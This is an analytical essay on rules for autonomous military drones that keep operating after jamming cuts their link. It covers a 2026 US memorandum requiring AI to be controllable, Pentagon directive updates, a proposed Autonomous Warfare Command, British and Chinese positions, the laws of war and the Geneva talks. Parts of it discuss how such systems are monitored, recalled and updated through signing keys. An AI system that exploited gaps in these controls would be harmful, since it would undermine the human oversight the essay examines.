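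President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This comes close to the test of knowing, directing and stopping. By the memorandum's definition, nobody can control the drones in the valley while the jamming lasts. But the requirement concerns a system's design, so the Pentagon could argue that a drone with a recall channel meets it even if an enemy sometimes blocks the channel.

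The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. It bars anyone from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract gives the government a claim against a supplier that cuts off a service, but it does not keep the service running. Because the memorandum covers AI systems, it may not apply to a satellite network that serves drones with little AI on board.

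Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 so that the AI systems it adopts respect the chain of command. No new version is publicly known, and an opinion article from that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as pending. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without publishing it, but it would then have to notify the defence committees within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

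The update could change what counts as a weapon. CSIS argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This is sensible, because if software picks every target and an operator only confirms its choices, the drones may count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review even though people make few of the judgements.

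It is also unclear how well the Pentagon follows its existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the surveyed projects were at an early stage, and the principles are only a memo. For autonomous weapons, however, the directive makes monitoring a condition of the second senior review.

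### Who commands the drones?

American drones have belonged to many separate programmes. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to create a "portfolio manager" for uncrewed systems who reports directly to its leaders. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the manager's office as a small one that recommends investments and develops a new way of buying drones, while the army, navy and other services keep most of the money.

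On 30 September Hegseth gave the same office the task of preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the work with Max Strasiser, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the dates from a memo that the two men issued on 30 November:

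| Target date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Vincent writes that a new command of this kind must be authorised by statute, but the National Law Review explains that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The second account is more precise, and it fits Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019. A Senate bill would create a similar command under another name.

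According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only the powers he already has, so delegation would not give the command its own budget. It could still give people who report directly to him a great deal of influence over which drones the forces buy, without a vote in Congress.

A single command would make it easier to find out who is responsible when something goes wrong. The Navy's drone boat accidents in 2025, for example, involved two Pentagon bodies and several contractors. One commander could set a common standard for what drones do when they lose contact with their operators, keep a register of runaway drones and answer Congress's questions about them.

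The command would not obviously concentrate the power to attack, because its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces. West and Strasiser promised in an October letter that regional commanders would choose their own mix of systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Those commanders normally receive orders from the president through the defense secretary, so an order to attack would follow the same path as now.

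Software is a greater worry than orders. If every region's drones took their updates from one headquarters, a faulty update could disable them all, and whoever held the signing keys could change how the drones behave. The Senate bill would also give the command authority over operational testing, but a headquarters under pressure to field drones quickly should not judge whether they are safe. On balance, one command would strengthen accountability, provided that an independent office tests the drones and another institution holds some of the keys.

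### Britain and China

British policy is close to the American one. Britain's main rulebook on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), calls for "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The policy behind it, the 2022 paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement.

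However, the 2022 paper accepts that a person can be involved either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. The drones in the valley are limited to 30 minutes and a defined area, so a British officer could argue that they remain under human control after the link fails. Under the policy, commanders and lawyers decide whether those limits were tight enough for a valley with a road through it.

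China has not published a directive comparable to 3000.09. Its clearest official statements are working papers for the talks in Geneva. In a 2018 paper, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 it called weapons with these features unacceptable, but said that highly autonomous weapons can be acceptable if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war.

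China defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that hardly any military would want one. A drone with a 30-minute timer falls outside the definition because the timer ends the attack. But a drone that no one can suspend does not meet China's standard for an acceptable weapon either. The jammed drones fall between the two categories, so China can use the same document to condemn a rival's fleet or defend its own. These are diplomatic papers, so they also reveal little about Chinese commanders' orders.

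### What the laws of war add

The laws of war apply to people and states, whatever weapon they use. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military gain, and take all feasible precautions. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers these duties customary law, which binds every state.

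Once the link is down, the officer learns nothing more about the valley, so the duty to cancel has almost no effect and the duty to take precautions before the launch matters much more. If the officer knew that refugees used the road and that the enemy had jammers nearby, it may have been unlawful to send drones with no recall channel, or to give them 30 minutes when 10 would have been enough. If nobody could have foreseen the bus, the attack may have been lawful even if it killed everyone on board.

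The table compares what the rules allow after the link fails.

| Rule | Targets an operator had already selected | New targets that the software finds |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | The drones may attack | They may not, unless senior officials approved such a weapon |
| US directive, 2023 | The drones may attack within the limits of time and area | They may, within the same limits, if senior officials approved the weapon or an exemption applies |
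| British policy | The drones may attack if human involvement was appropriate | They may, if limits set in advance are enough in that setting |
| China's 2022 paper | Unclear, because nobody can suspend the attack | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Laws of war | The drones may attack if the officer took feasible precautions | The same test applies, but it is harder to meet |

A state is responsible for unlawful harm that its armed forces cause, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the US directive, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons are also expected to comply with the law of war, and NATO's principles for military AI call for "clear human responsibility". In the valley, at least the officer and whoever approved the mission would bear that responsibility.

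Criminal guilt is harder to establish. A court would usually have to find that the officer intended to hit civilians or knew that the drones would, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so that rule covers only crimes by the people who programmed or launched it. If an unforeseen software fault caused the harm, the state might owe compensation even though no individual could be punished.

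Jamming the link is normally a lawful defence that an attacker should expect, so it does not make the enemy responsible. The enemy would be responsible if it used false navigation signals to steer a drone into the bus on purpose, because it would then have chosen the target.

### The Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

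In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one finished by the end of the year. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

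The ICRC saw the outcome as a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on all others. Since 2021 it has asked that these restrictions limit how long and where a weapon operates and what types of target it attacks, and that people be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. The drones in the valley might meet the limits, but they would fail the requirement for timely intervention unless they could still receive a recall command.

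Counts of the states on each side vary because they measure different things. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries have called for a complete ban in advance. The campaign groups Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots count more than 120 that support a legally binding instrument. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that, in the ICRC's words, calls on states "to negotiate an instrument", which need not be binding.

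The United States does not support a ban. It argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. It has also promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Russia has long maintained that existing law makes new binding rules unnecessary. Israel has taken a similar view and also stresses the weapons' possible benefits. All three voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution that favoured moving towards negotiations. Some states prevented a stronger mandate in 2026, but Anews does not name them.

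The need for consensus shaped the mandate's wording. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument, which supporters of a treaty can read as negotiation and opponents as more discussion. The states disagreed most about whether the instrument should be binding, and the experts will now advise on that. The mandate goes somewhat further than the previous one, from 2023, which covered only the elements of a possible instrument. But the members still decide by consensus, so any of them can block a binding protocol in 2028.

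The same pressure affects the substance of the experts' 2025 draft, which refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word many other states want, and qualifies both. Every government can accept it because each can decide what suits its own context, but the officer in the valley could not use it to decide whether to launch.

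States that want a stricter treaty could negotiate it elsewhere without the objectors. They did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A drone treaty made this way could have clear rules but not bind the states with the largest fleets.

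Older law on mines offers a more precise model. In 1907 a convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. A 1996 protocol to the convention that the Geneva conference was reviewing sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel have accepted the protocol.

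Neither rule covers drones, but they show that states can agree, sometimes by consensus, on how long a weapon may stay dangerous after people lose control of it. For the drones in the valley, such a rule could require the warheads to disarm after a set number of minutes without contact. Jamming would then defeat some lawful attacks by cutting contact, so negotiators could allow a longer time for attacks on targets that a person has already identified and a very short time for drones still searching for a target.
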